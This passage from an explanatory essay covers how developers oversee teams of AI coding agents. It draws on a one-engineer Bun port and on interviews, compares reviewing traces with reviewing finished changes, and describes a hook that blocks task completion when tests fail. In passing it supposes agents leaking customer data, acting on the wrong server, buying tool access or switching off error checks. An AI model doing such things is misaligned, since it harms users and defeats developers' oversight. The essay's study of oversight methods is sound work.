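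One person can't have checked that much code by reading it. Reading every line once in 11 ten-hour days would require reading 81 lines a minute, with no time to think about them. The workflows averaged about 10,700 lines each, and the engineer had to handle four or five a day. That left time to consider each workflow's plan, its test results and a few samples of its code, so most of the checking had to come from tests and other automated reviews.

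Porting a program suits this way of working unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. A developer can run the same tests on both and investigate any differences. One developer whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed imagined that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let the agent rewrite it whenever the requirements changed.

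A person still has to judge whether the tests cover enough, whether to accept a difference between the old and new versions, and whether other developers will be able to maintain the new code. Tests written for the old program might also miss a fault that only the new one can have. For example, the new version might give the right answers but use more memory after running for several days.

Sumner's account describes one project from the point of view of someone who wanted it to succeed. The work used a model that wasn't yet publicly available, and Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. The account is good evidence that one engineer can direct a port of this size, but much weaker evidence about how many defects remained. Other people will be able to judge that better after using the new version for a while.

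### Watching the work or reviewing the result

The Bun port and the interviews both suggest that developers prefer to review finished changes. A finished change contains one version of the code, without the failed attempts and abandoned searches that fill a trace, and tests can run on it. The developer can choose when to review it, and someone else can check it without having followed the run. When 16 agents work at once, a developer can hardly read their activity as it arrives.

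But a finished change shows only what happened to the project's files. Even a perfect review of it might not reveal that an agent sent customer data to an outside service, ran a command on the wrong server or bought access to a tool, so these actions still need approval gates. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed already worried about where their data went.

Late review also creates more rework when an early decision was wrong. If the agents switch off error checks in the first file, they may do the same in the other 39, and the developer will have to read and redo all of them. Anthropic advises users to check on a team's progress and redirect approaches that aren't working, because a long unattended run increases the risk of wasted effort. It gives no figures, but the advice is sensible when many agents follow the same instructions.

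Developers can get much of the benefit of both methods by reviewing finished work in stages. They might read the plan and the first few results closely, then let the remaining agents run and rely more on tests. With agent teams, a developer can enforce part of this by attaching a small program that runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete. If the tests fail, the program can block the completion and send the agent an explanation. This check is more reliable than the agent's own judgement, but only for faults that the tests can find.

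The consultant would gain less than a developer from reviewing finished work, because no existing program shows the right prices and tests can therefore check less of the work. The consultant could still use the staged approach by checking the first two or three prices against the suppliers' websites before the agents collect the others. If those prices include tax, the consultant could then correct the instructions once for the whole table.
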